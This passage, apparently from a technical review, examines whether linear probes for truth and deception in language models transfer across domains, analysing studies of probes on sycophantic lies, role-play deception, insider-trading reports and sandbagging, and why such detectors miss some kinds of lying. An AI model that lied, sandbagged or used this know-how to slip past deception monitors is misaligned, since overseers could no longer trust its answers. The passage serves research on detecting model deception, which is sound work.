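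Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about six topics and tested them on several other kinds of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored above chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on exam and trivia questions, and on most tests that required the model to use a passage in its prompt. These results show that some information transfers but not that most of it does.

One of their tests shows more clearly how well the probe transfers. Llama wrote 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of all the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were correct. It therefore accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones. This is well above chance, but if Llama had a single notion of truth that a probe could read equally well in statements and trivia answers, the probe should have rejected more of the wrong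 answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data would help probes transfer to other datasets. They first trained probes for LLaMA2-7b-chat only on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Logistic regression was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but 54.4% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of the difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%.

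They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which came from three kinds left out of training: short-answer questions, summarization and sentence completion. Accuracy was now 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for the difference of means, compared with 64.8% for asking the model whether each answer was correct. In Mistral-7B, the difference of means reached 77.1%. The number of tasks affected accuracy much more than the number of examples, and ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800.

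We would expect this pattern if the TruthfulQA probes had learned cues, because examples from other tasks help a probe ignore a cue, while more examples with the same cue don't. The scores on new kinds of task also count against complete fragmentation, as Kumar's results on unseen styles do. But the datasets may share a cue. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write false answers for many datasets that came with only correct answers, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognizing GPT-4's writing.

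Liu and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Azizian and colleagues, who saw large drops after training on six tasks. Part of the disagreement is about the standard of comparison. Liu and colleagues' logistic regression was 69.2% accurate on unseen tasks and 79.1% accurate when the training data also included the target datasets. The first figure is about two-thirds of the way from guessing to the second, which one could call either good transfer or a substantial loss.

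The loss also varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.9% on NQ, but from 90.2% to 64.0% on the summarization dataset XSum. A probe trained on XSum may have scored so high partly because it learned how the false summaries differed in style. If so, a shared probe could not have come close to 90% using the truth signal alone.

### Types of deception

A similar dispute is whether models represent deception as one concept or many. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by placing the same factual sentences after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They left out the last five tokens of each sentence so that the probes would detect the intention rather than whether the sentence was true. The baseline probe used a general instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person.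 Another 16 probes used instructions for specific types of deception, such as white lies, evasion and concealment.

Over ten deception datasets, the baseline had an average AUROC of 0.689. A single probe chosen on validation data averaged 0.721, and choosing the best of the specific probes for each dataset gave an average of 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues take the larger gain from choosing a probe for each dataset as evidence that deception is heterogeneous, and advise developers to build probes for the types of deception that concern them most.

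The two gains aren't directly comparable, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the single probe using held-out examples from three of the datasets, but chose each specific probe as the best of 16 on the test data itself. If each of the 16 had an independent 50% chance of beating the baseline, all of them would fail only once in 65,536 cases, so it is unsurprising that on every dataset at least one beat it.

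Some of the datasets are also small, including one with 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses. On that many examples, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the highest AUROC among 16 independent useless probes would average about 0.64. The effect is smaller here because the real probes often agree and most of the datasets are larger.

Chance can't explain the whole gain. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half, that probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random choice. But ranks don't show how much of the 0.108 gain would remain on the second half. Both halves also contain the same cues, so a probe that matched a dataset's peculiarities would come first on both.

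A better test is to choose the probe in advance. Natarajan and colleagues had a model generate a dataset for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with the three expected from random ranking. Matching therefore helps somewhat, but many other probes also scored highly on several of these datasets, which Natarajan and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shared signal of deceptive intent.

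Nearly a third of the average gain came from one dataset, in which a model under pressure lies about facts it knows. The baseline scored 0.374 there, and the probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. The baseline's score is below chance, which suggests that it relies on a cue that is reversed in this dataset. In some of the examples, the model plays a role that calls for lying, such as a company's spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline classifies truthful answers in such a role as deceptive. That would be the same confusion of truth with compliance that von Klinski and colleagues found in other lie detectors.

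Matching the type of deception also didn't explain most of the failure. Probes trained on the deception datasets themselves had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Either those probes used cues specific to each dataset, or the 16 types don't correspond to the ways the model represents deception.

### The effect of layer, difficulty and prompt

The results in a transfer table are specific to the layers and prompts used. Poulis and colleagues varied both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using factual statements about cities and arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52". The labels marked whether the statement in the prompt was true, not whether the model's answer was correct.

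Probes could read the truth of simple factual statements from the early or middle layers, but they could read the truth of arithmetic statements only from much later layers. Probes trained on factual statements at a middle layer would therefore transfer poorly to arithmetic simply because the model had not yet computed the sums. Layer choice probably doesn't explain what Azizian and colleagues found, since they used the last layer and got similar results three-quarters of the way through the model.

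Difficulty had a similar effect. Probe scores dropped as soon as the model had to count over three cities instead of two, even when the probes were trained on that task. All the questions concerned the locations of cities, so the model had the necessary knowledge. In these cases there was little truth information for any linear probe to read, so poor transfer is not evidence of a second truth direction.

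The conclusion could change with the prompt. When the prompt contained only the statement, probes trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then retrained the probes, the arithmetic probes transferred almost perfectly to simple facts, including negated ones. Neither random words of the same length nor an instruction to read the sentence had this effect. In the Gemma models, the question mainly improved transfer from counting tasks to simple facts, so its effect depends on the model.

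Probes trained on activations from the prompt without the question often failed on activations from the prompt with it, and the probe directions for the two prompts had low cosine similarity. Both prompts contained the same statements, so a table that treated each prompt as a domain would seem to show two notions of truth for those statements.

However, the direction that appears after the question may represent the model's upcoming answer, "Yes" or "No", rather than truth. A probe could detect that answer in arithmetic and factual statements alike. Asking the model whether each statement is incorrect would separate the two possibilities, because the right answer for a true statement would then be "No".

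## Searching for a shared direction that single-domain probes miss

Two probes can fail on each other's domains even when one direction works in both. A simple way to look for such a direction is to train a joint probe, which is a single probe trained on pooled data from several domains.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an extensive search of this kind. The researchers propose that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain may learn a mixture of these.

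### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Their main dataset contains true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all but the ethical ones. It made statements false in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information, so that no single kind of wording would distinguish the false ones. Most statements appear as a model's reply to "Please tell me a fact."

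A sixth dataset covers sycophantic lying. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics exam questions with no other context, and took its answers to be its beliefs. They then asked again, adding an expert's biography and the expert's answer. The model lies if it abandons its original answer to agree with the expert. In the matching honest example, the expert gives the model's original answer and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't use agreement to distinguish lies from honest answers.

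In the expectation-inverted dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply is a true or false statement. The user expects falsehoods, so the researchers label the true statements as lies. They also use three existing datasets of the model's own responses, on role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging.

They trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the average activation over the reply at layer 33. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. The five truth types also transferred well to one another. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. This was partly because the researchers had chosen the layer and the kind of probe for good transfer among these types. Poulis and colleagues add that the types are similar in difficulty, which they found to matter for transfer.

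On the two lying datasets, probes trained on the truth types scored only about 0.55. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the truth types. But on each domain, a joint probe trained on all the domains did about as well as the best single-domain probe. The researchers conclude that general truth directions exist and that single-domain probes fail to find them.

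The score of 0.28 is partly a result of the labels. If the researchers had labelled the true statements in the expectation-inverted dataset as true, the probe's AUROC would have been 0.72, so it seems to track literal truth to some extent. The joint probe can't be a detector of literal truth, because it has to rank true statements above false ones in most domains and below them in this one. It could do this by detecting whether a reply is what the user asked for, which is a true statement when the user wants a fact and a false one when the user wants a dishonest character. That wouldn't obviously help with sycophantic lies, so the joint probe probably combines several kinds of information.

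In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit from training probes jointly on question-answering datasets. Probes trained on a single dataset had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Joint training raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

### Joint probes in the toy worlds

A joint probe can succeed even if the domains share nothing. In world B, where the source activation is (c, 0) and the target activation is (0, c), the joint probe (1, 1) scores c in both domains. With more domains, a probe can still add up one direction for each. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 coordinates, more than enough for ten directions that don't interfere. A joint probe has to fail only if the encodings conflict, for example if one is the reverse of another.

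A shared direction should still work on a domain left out of training, where a sum of separate directions fails. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested its joint probe only on domains that were in the training data, and the researchers warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained probes. Liu and colleagues tested on unseen tasks and found fairly good transfer, whereas Azizian and colleagues saw large losses.

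Another check is to remove the joint probe's direction from the activations and see what remains. In world B, the concept can still be read in each domain after removing (1, 1), but with opposite signs, so a new probe trained on one domain misclassifies every example in the other.

In world A, the activation is (c, 2s), and the cue s equals the concept c only in the source. Logistic regression on the pooled data learns the concept direction (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves (0, 2s). The concept can still be read perfectly from the source activations because s equals c there, but accuracy on the target drops to chance.

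| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probe | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Its accuracy in source and target | 100% | 100% |
| After removal: new probe trained and tested on the source | 100% | 100% |
| After removal: new probe trained and tested on the target | 50% | 100% |
| After removal: new source probe tested on the target | 50% | 0% |

Whether a joint probe finds the shared direction depends on how it is fitted. In world A, a difference of means on the pooled data gives (1, 1), because the cue agrees with the concept in three-quarters of the examples. The resulting score, c + 2s, always has the sign of the cue, so the probe is right only half the time in the target. A failed joint probe therefore doesn't prove fragmentation either.

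A probe that adds up separate directions also adds up their noise. Suppose each of ten domains has its own coordinate, with independent noise of the same size. The joint probe's score then has √10, or about 3.2, times as much noise as a single-domain probe's. If the single-domain probe has an AUROC of 0.95, the joint probe's AUROC would be about 0.70. The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* showed no such loss, which counts against this simple form of fragmentation. However, real noise is far from equal in all directions, and if the two classes are very far apart, even a threefold loss of separation barely changes the AUROC.

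### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

Azizian and colleagues based their claim that truth directions are orthogonal partly on the low cosine similarity between probes. That measure ignores how much the activations vary along each direction, so the researchers behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes this into account. For two probes u and v, it is

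cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0. For the weighted cosine, the numerator is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and both uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so the weighted cosine is 0.99/1.01 ≈ 0.98. The probes' weights differ only on a coordinate that barely varies, so they give nearly the same scores.

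In the researchers' data, most of the variation lies in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. For each pair of domains, they computed the cosine between the probe trained on the first and the probe trained on the second, weighted by the covariance of the second domain's data. A linear fit to this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, including some with almost perfect transfer, so a near-zero cosine between probes is poor evidence that a model represents truth in separate ways.

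Three of the four researchers, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, followed this up in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026). The Mahalanobis cosine's R² was between 0.94 and 0.99 across three models, several layers, and datasets about truth, gender and ordinary language tasks. The ordinary cosine's R² was as low as 0.06.

The close fit is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the same data, since uᵀΣv is the covariance between the scores u · x and v · x. If the reference probe, which is trained on the target, separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores nearly match the labels, so a probe that correlates with it must also correlate with the labels.

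The proof by Ying and colleagues makes this precise. Let s be the gap between the source probe's average scores for target positives and target negatives, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and the scores within each class follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the reference probe separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine approaches

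s/√(4 + s²).

This also equals the correlation between the source probe's scores and the true labels. Both formulas give S-shaped curves in s, and the curves are so similar that plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line, with a slope of 1/√π (about 0.56) in the middle.

| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine | 0.5 + 0.56 × weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
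| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The theory also predicts when the fit gets worse. On the truth datasets, R² fell to 0.79 when Ying and colleagues used differences of means instead of logistic regression, and to 0.83 when they used only the covariance within each class. In simulations, R² fell to 0.84 when the classes were unbalanced to varying degrees and to 0.67 when they were close together. The reference probe requires labelled target data, which limits its practical use because anyone with such data can measure the AUROC directly.

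The weighted cosine measures how much two probes agree, so it can't show whether a cue or a change in the encoding made them disagree. In world A, where a cue causes the poor transfer, the source probe (1, 2) scores target examples as c + 4s, and the target probe (1, 0) scores them as c. The correlation between these scores is 1/√17, or about 0.24. In world B, a change in the encoding causes the poor transfer. Suppose we modify this world so that the target activation is (n + c/4, c), where n is +1 or −1 at random. The source probe (1, 0) then scores target examples as n + c/4. This is a quarter of the score in world A, with n in place of s, so the AUROC and the correlation with a probe that outputs c are the same as in world A.

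### Base models and chat models

The researchers also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. They trained probes on the truth types other than ethical and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 for their chat versions. The weighted cosine between the truth and sycophancy probes was also higher in the base models.

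They suggest that further training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The true and false statements were the same for both versions, so their wording alone can't explain the drop. But further training could also have made a cue in those statements more prominent, and a probe trained on the statements would transfer worse even if the representation of truth had not changed.

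The result also depends on how the researchers fitted the probes. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only when they increased the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1. This penalty affects which of several usable directions a probe learns, so the difference is at least partly due to the probes. Even in the base models, the score of 0.74 is well below the near-perfect score of a probe trained on sycophantic lies.

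### Removing directions in stages

The researchers adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to look for general and specific directions separately. INLP trains a probe, removes the probe's direction from the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. Their version first does this with all domains pooled, to find general directions, then with smaller groups of related domains, and finally with each domain alone.

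The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. The next four directions, each orthogonal to the earlier ones, also worked across domains. After the researchers removed the general and group directions, probes trained on a single domain were still accurate in that domain but close to chance in others. The researchers take these results as constructive evidence that a model has both very general and very specific truth directions.

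Neither half of the result is decisive. Finding five general directions does not rule out a version of world B with more coordinates. In the original world B, no second joint probe can work after (1, 1) is removed. But suppose each domain has two coordinates of its own, so that the source activation is (c, c, 0, 0) and the target activation is (0, 0, c, c). The probes (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) are then at right angles, and both are perfect in both domains. More coordinates per domain would allow more such probes. The researchers acknowledge that their general directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones.

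The specific directions, however, may be spurious cues. In world A, the probe that remains after removing the concept direction uses only the cue, so it is perfect in the source and useless in the target. We would expect a quirk of one dataset to produce a direction that predicts the labels only in that dataset. The researchers acknowledge that their model-written statements may contain subtle biases and spurious features.

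The reversed sign that identifies world B is also hard to detect when there are many domains. Suppose ten domains each have one coordinate and we remove the sum of all ten. For a probe trained on one domain, the overlap with each other domain is then negative and one-ninth as large as the overlap with its own. With enough noise to lower the probe's AUROC on its own domain to 0.95, its AUROC on the others would be about 0.43. The near-chance scores after staged removal might therefore come from either leftover cues or separate encodings.

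### Erasing one kind of truth

The researchers also used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) to look for directions shared by some domains but not all. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear probe from reading a given concept from them. The researchers erased the information about truth in one domain, applied the same change to the activations from every domain, and then retrained and retested all the probes.

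Probes for the erased domain fell to chance, as intended. Probes for the other domains remained almost perfect on their own data, so they didn't depend on the erased directions. But after an erasure, a probe might still transfer to some domains and fail completely in others where it had worked before. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased domain and the training domain. The researchers conclude that the domains have partly overlapping sets of truth directions.

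World A shows that the concept remaining readable in other domains after erasure is weaker evidence than it seems. Source activations lie along (1, 2), so erasing the concept there removes that direction. This reduces a target activation (c, 2s) to a multiple of c − s. Since c − s is 0 or 2 for positives and 0 or −2 for negatives, the AUROC is 0.875. With a second cue of the same kind, a probe could reach 0.97. The concept remains largely readable in the target, even though it has only one direction, because the erased direction mixed the concept with the cue.

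To summarize the transfer and erasure scores, the researchers fitted a model that divides the activation space into parts, each used by a particular set of domains. The model assigned the most capacity to parts shared by three to six domains. But it treats everything a probe can use as a truth direction, so if three datasets happened to share a spurious cue, it would count that cue as truth information common to all three. It also can't represent scores below chance, because a probe's reliance on each part can't be negative.

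### Steering with general and specific directions

To test whether the directions from the staged removal affect a model's answers, the researchers added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

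before and after the change.

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it made both answers more likely but increased the wrong one more. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. The effects were larger on questions where the model already favored the correct answer, and the researchers say that the directions changed the model's confidence but did not reliably reverse its answers.

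The positive effect is some evidence that the specific directions are more than quirks of their datasets, because there is no obvious reason why a cue that only reflected how the false statements were written would favor correct answers on SimpleQA. But a shift of 0.05 is small, and comparing it with the effect of random directions of the same length would show how much of it is due to truth.

The researchers suggest that the general direction fails because it is a sum of specific directions, and only those affect the output. In World B, (1, 1) is such a sum, but steering along it would still push the source activation the right way. For a vector of length 1, the push along the source coordinate would be 0.71 instead of 1, so adding up separate directions should weaken the effect rather than reverse it.

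Their other explanation accounts better for the sign. The general direction came from data that included sycophantic lies, and the sycophancy direction lowered the difference even more than the general one did. SimpleQA also favors directions from factual datasets because it tests factual knowledge. It would be fairer to compare the directions by steering the model on tasks from several domains, including some where a specific factual direction has no advantage.

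### Transferable directions within a single source

A joint probe needs labelled examples from several domains. Yoo and Skapars instead looked for a transferable direction in one source dataset, 231 role-playing responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probe did nearly as well as probes trained on the target data once they restricted it to a few principal components of the source activations. They chose these components from the top 100 by searching with target labels.

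The search starts with no components. At each step, it tries adding each remaining component to those already chosen, trains a probe on source data using only that set, and measures the probe's AUROC on labelled target examples. It keeps the component that raises the AUROC most and stops when none raises it by more than 0.001. On average it chose 15 components for insider-trading reports, 14 for sandbagging and 8 for a third target, in which the model is asked to confirm that it did not use inside information. The improved scores come from target examples that the search did not use.

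The search used target labels, so it shows only that a suitable subset exists. The obvious ways to find that subset without those labels fail. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the source probe transferred about as well as using all the activations. Choosing those with the largest weights in a target-trained probe did well on insider-trading reports but worse than chance on sandbagging.

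The selected components also don't form one shared subspace. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, only five components were selected for more than one target, and none were selected for all three. Random sets of the same sizes would have about four overlaps. The overlap may be low partly because nothing in the search makes it choose the same component for different targets when several are equally useful.

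The search could also produce good scores when the model has no shared direction. Suppose deception has unrelated directions in the source and the target, each spread over many of the 100 components. By chance, the source and target probes would give about half of those components weights of the same sign. A search guided by target labels could keep the components whose signs match and discard the others, and the resulting probe would transfer. World B excludes this possibility only because its second coordinate never varies in the source. The good scores are therefore weaker evidence for a spurious cue than a comparison with world B suggests.

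Yoo and Skapars also tried a version without target labels. They gave GPT-5-mini the source responses at the two extremes of each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception in other settings. No component scored above 6. They kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs and trained a probe on those.

| Target | All source activations | 19 components chosen without target labels | Search with target labels |
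|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The label-free version closed 78% of the gap to the labelled search on insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. It is better evidence for a shared direction because the same components, chosen without the targets, helped on both. Several of these components contrasted denial or deflection with admission or specific detail, a contrast that plausibly occurs in insider-trading reports too. The gain on sandbagging may have been smaller because this contrast is less obviously relevant when the model gives wrong answers on purpose.

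Standard selection can also miss good features that a model already has. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether Gemma 2 represents a question as answerable. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, here 131,000. They picked the features that best predicted answerability on SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage. They then tested those features on two other reading datasets, on equations with missing variables, and on questions about people who may or may not be famous.

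For every dataset, at least one feature was over 80% accurate. But the features picked on SQuAD were often not among the accurate ones for other datasets, and combining up to five of them didn't improve on the best single feature on new data. Ordinary linear probes were about 90% accurate on SQuAD and also transferred unevenly. When Heindrich and colleagues trained ten of them on different random samples of SQuAD, the probes had similar directions, as measured by ordinary cosine similarity, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely.

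This shows that a failed probe may have overlooked a useful feature, but not that the feature represents answerability in general. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the questions about people depend on special features for knowledge of celebrities. Such a feature would predict answerability very well on those questions but would not help with an equation that is missing a variable.

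## Whether the concept can still be read from the new data

A shared direction can exist only if the model still encodes the concept in the new examples. In toy world C the model doesn't encode it, and something similar could happen when text is garbled.

Researchers can check whether the concept is still readable by training a fresh probe on some labelled target examples and testing it on others. The fresh probe's score, which goes on the diagonal of a transfer table, splits the original probe's loss in a transfer test into two parts. Suppose the original probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on its source data and 0.60 on the target data, and the fresh probe reaches 0.80 on the target data. A spurious cue or fragmentation would have to explain the drop from 0.80 to 0.60. The drop from 0.95 to 0.80 means that the concept is harder to read in the target data or that a spurious cue inflated the source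 score.

A high score rules out world C, unless the target has its own spurious cue. A low score is less conclusive because the model may encode the concept in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read, the labels may be poor, or the probe may have been trained on too few labeled examples.

### Too few labels and shifted thresholds

A simple calculation shows how much the number of labels matters. Suppose activations have d coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the concept separates the two classes by 3 along one direction. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. A difference of means computed from n labelled examples, half of them positive, also has a random error with variance 4/n in every coordinate. Relative to the noise, the gap between the classes shrinks from 3 to about

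s = 3² / √(3² + 4d/n),

and the AUROC is Φ(s/√2).

| Labelled target examples | AUROC with 4,096 coordinates | AUROC with 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With 100 labels and 4,096 coordinates, the fresh probe scores poorly even though the concept is clear in the activations. Real models fall between the two columns, because most of the variation in their activations lies along relatively few directions. Researchers can check whether too few labels are the problem by training the source probe on equally few examples, or by seeing whether the fresh probe's score is still rising as they add labels.

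Retraining also resets a probe's threshold, so it can hide a shift in the scores. If the source probe's score is c in the source and c + 3 in the target, where c is +1 or −1, retraining raises accuracy on the target from 50% to 100%, even though the original direction already ranked the examples perfectly. Researchers can avoid mistaking this shift for a change of encoding by refitting the threshold alone before they retrain the weights, or by comparing AUROCs.

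### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used fresh probes to test whether models still distinguish true from false when the wording is unfamiliar. Their study, mostly by researchers at Meta, covered ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They took Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, along with questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, which they paired with right and wrong answers. They then altered the text in five ways:

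- Typos: They replaced, deleted or inserted one to five characters at random positions.
- Punctuation: They inserted a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- Word order: They rearranged sentences to resemble the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars*.
- Translation: They used a machine translation model to produce French and Spanish versions.
- Negation: They negated each statement, which reverses its truth value but requires the same facts.

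To measure how unfamiliar the result was, they used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N is

exp{−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)}.

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Higher perplexity means the text is less predictable to the model. OLMo's training data is public, so Haller and colleagues could check perplexity against it. Across versions of the true-or-false dataset, average perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the text's six-token sequences occurred in the training data.

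They trained and tested probes on each altered version, so a probe for statements with typos learned from other statements with typos. Failed transfer therefore can't explain a decline in performance. They used a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), a method that prompts the model with six examples and a question about whether a statement is correct, then compares the model's probabilities for the two possible answers.

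For Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original true-or-false statements, but AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity for each method. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for P(True). The next table gives the slopes for the neural-network probe in four of the models.

| Model | True-or-false statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
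|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

Haller and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across models, but all four slopes for Gemma-3-4B are within one standard error of zero. They also call the slopes standardized, but an ordinary standardized slope with one predictor can't be steeper than −1, so these must be on another scale. Unless that scale adjusts for each model's perplexities, a model whose perplexity rises half as much will have twice the slope for the same loss of AUROC. The figures for the 70B model therefore don't establish that it lost the most AUROC.

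Typos and changes to punctuation and word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Translation lowered it more, although it didn't measurably raise perplexity. Bürger and colleagues succeeded with German statements, but the difference may be due to the quality of the translations or the choice of layer.

Negation did not affect the AUROC of either probe. Haller and colleagues infer that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated statements came from the trained probes, not from the model's representations. The retrained probes show that the activations contain enough information to label negated statements. But a probe trained only on negated statements could succeed by detecting associations like the one between Paris and France, which are present exactly when the negated statement is false. P(True) did get worse on negated statements,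 which fits this possibility.

### Differences by topic and the case for shallow knowledge

Haller and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B to compare the topics in MMLU. Sociology started at an AUROC of 0.80 with a slope of −0.57, while high school world history started at 0.83 with a slope of −2.04. They found that topics with lower perplexity were not more robust, and suggest that more training text on a topic may not make the model's knowledge of it more robust.

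Question length may explain much of this pattern. The five topics with the steepest slopes (professional medicine, professional law and three history topics) also have the longest questions, by a wide margin. Long passages tend to have low perplexity because the earlier words help a model predict the later ones.

Some topics look robust only because their AUROC started low and had little room to fall. Virology had a slope of −0.05, but its AUROC started at only 0.59. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, but they kept topics with low starting AUROCs in their comparison of topics.

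They conclude that models have shallow knowledge that depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. The decline also occurred on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so it isn't limited to facts the model never knew. But a low score from a fresh probe isn't enough to support the conclusion.

The altered text must still contain the fact. A typo that changes one digit of a year can make a true statement false, and a reader can't always tell. The probe must also be applied to the right layer. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that models compute the truth of harder statements in later layers, so altered statements may need a later layer too.

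The problem must also lie in the model's knowledge and not its reading of the text. A model that fails to recognize a misspelled name can't retrieve its knowledge of the person, even if that knowledge is intact. P(True) doesn't separate the two problems, because it also requires the model to read the altered statement. Having the model correct the text first would help. If the probe then did well on the corrected version, that would show the model already had the knowledge.

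### A fixed test set with different training sets

Stacey and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their study of probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They kept each test set fixed and changed only the probe's training data, so the target activations contained the same information throughout. They scored probes with the prediction-rejection ratio. This involves discarding answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and measuring the average correctness of the rest. If A is the area under the resulting curve, the ratio is

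(A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

The table shows results in Llama-3.1-8B for a small neural network that reads the middle layer. Every training set had 1,800 examples.

| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset used for testing | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
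| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The first row is the fresh-probe test. Its score of 0.63 for short answers shows that lost information can't explain the lower scores in the other rows. A score computed without training, from the probabilities the model gave its own answers, reached 0.57. A threshold shift can't explain the lower scores either, because the ratio depends only on how the probe ranks the answers. For probes trained on different tasks, using four times as many source training examples raised the average over three datasets only from 0.30 to 0.32.

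Stacey and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a changed relationship between activations and correctness, but a cue in the source data could also produce that change. Suppose longer summaries contain more errors, and a probe trained on summaries partly detects length. The short answers average about two words, so their length has little to do with whether they are correct. The probe would do badly on them even if the model encoded correctness the same way in both datasets.

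Their plots of the activations can't show whether the concept can still be read from the target data. They fitted two directions to the source labels and projected the target activations onto them. The projections of correct and incorrect answers overlapped, but they would also overlap in world A, where the source direction mixes the concept with a cue.

The scores for long answers depend heavily on where the labels come from. On PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions, a probe trained and tested on the dataset scored 0.39 with labels from an automatic measure of factual consistency and 0.69 with labels from GPT-5. A probe trained on GPT-5's labels scored −0.08 against the automatic ones. A fresh probe's low score on long answers may therefore reflect the labels more than a lack of information in the activations.

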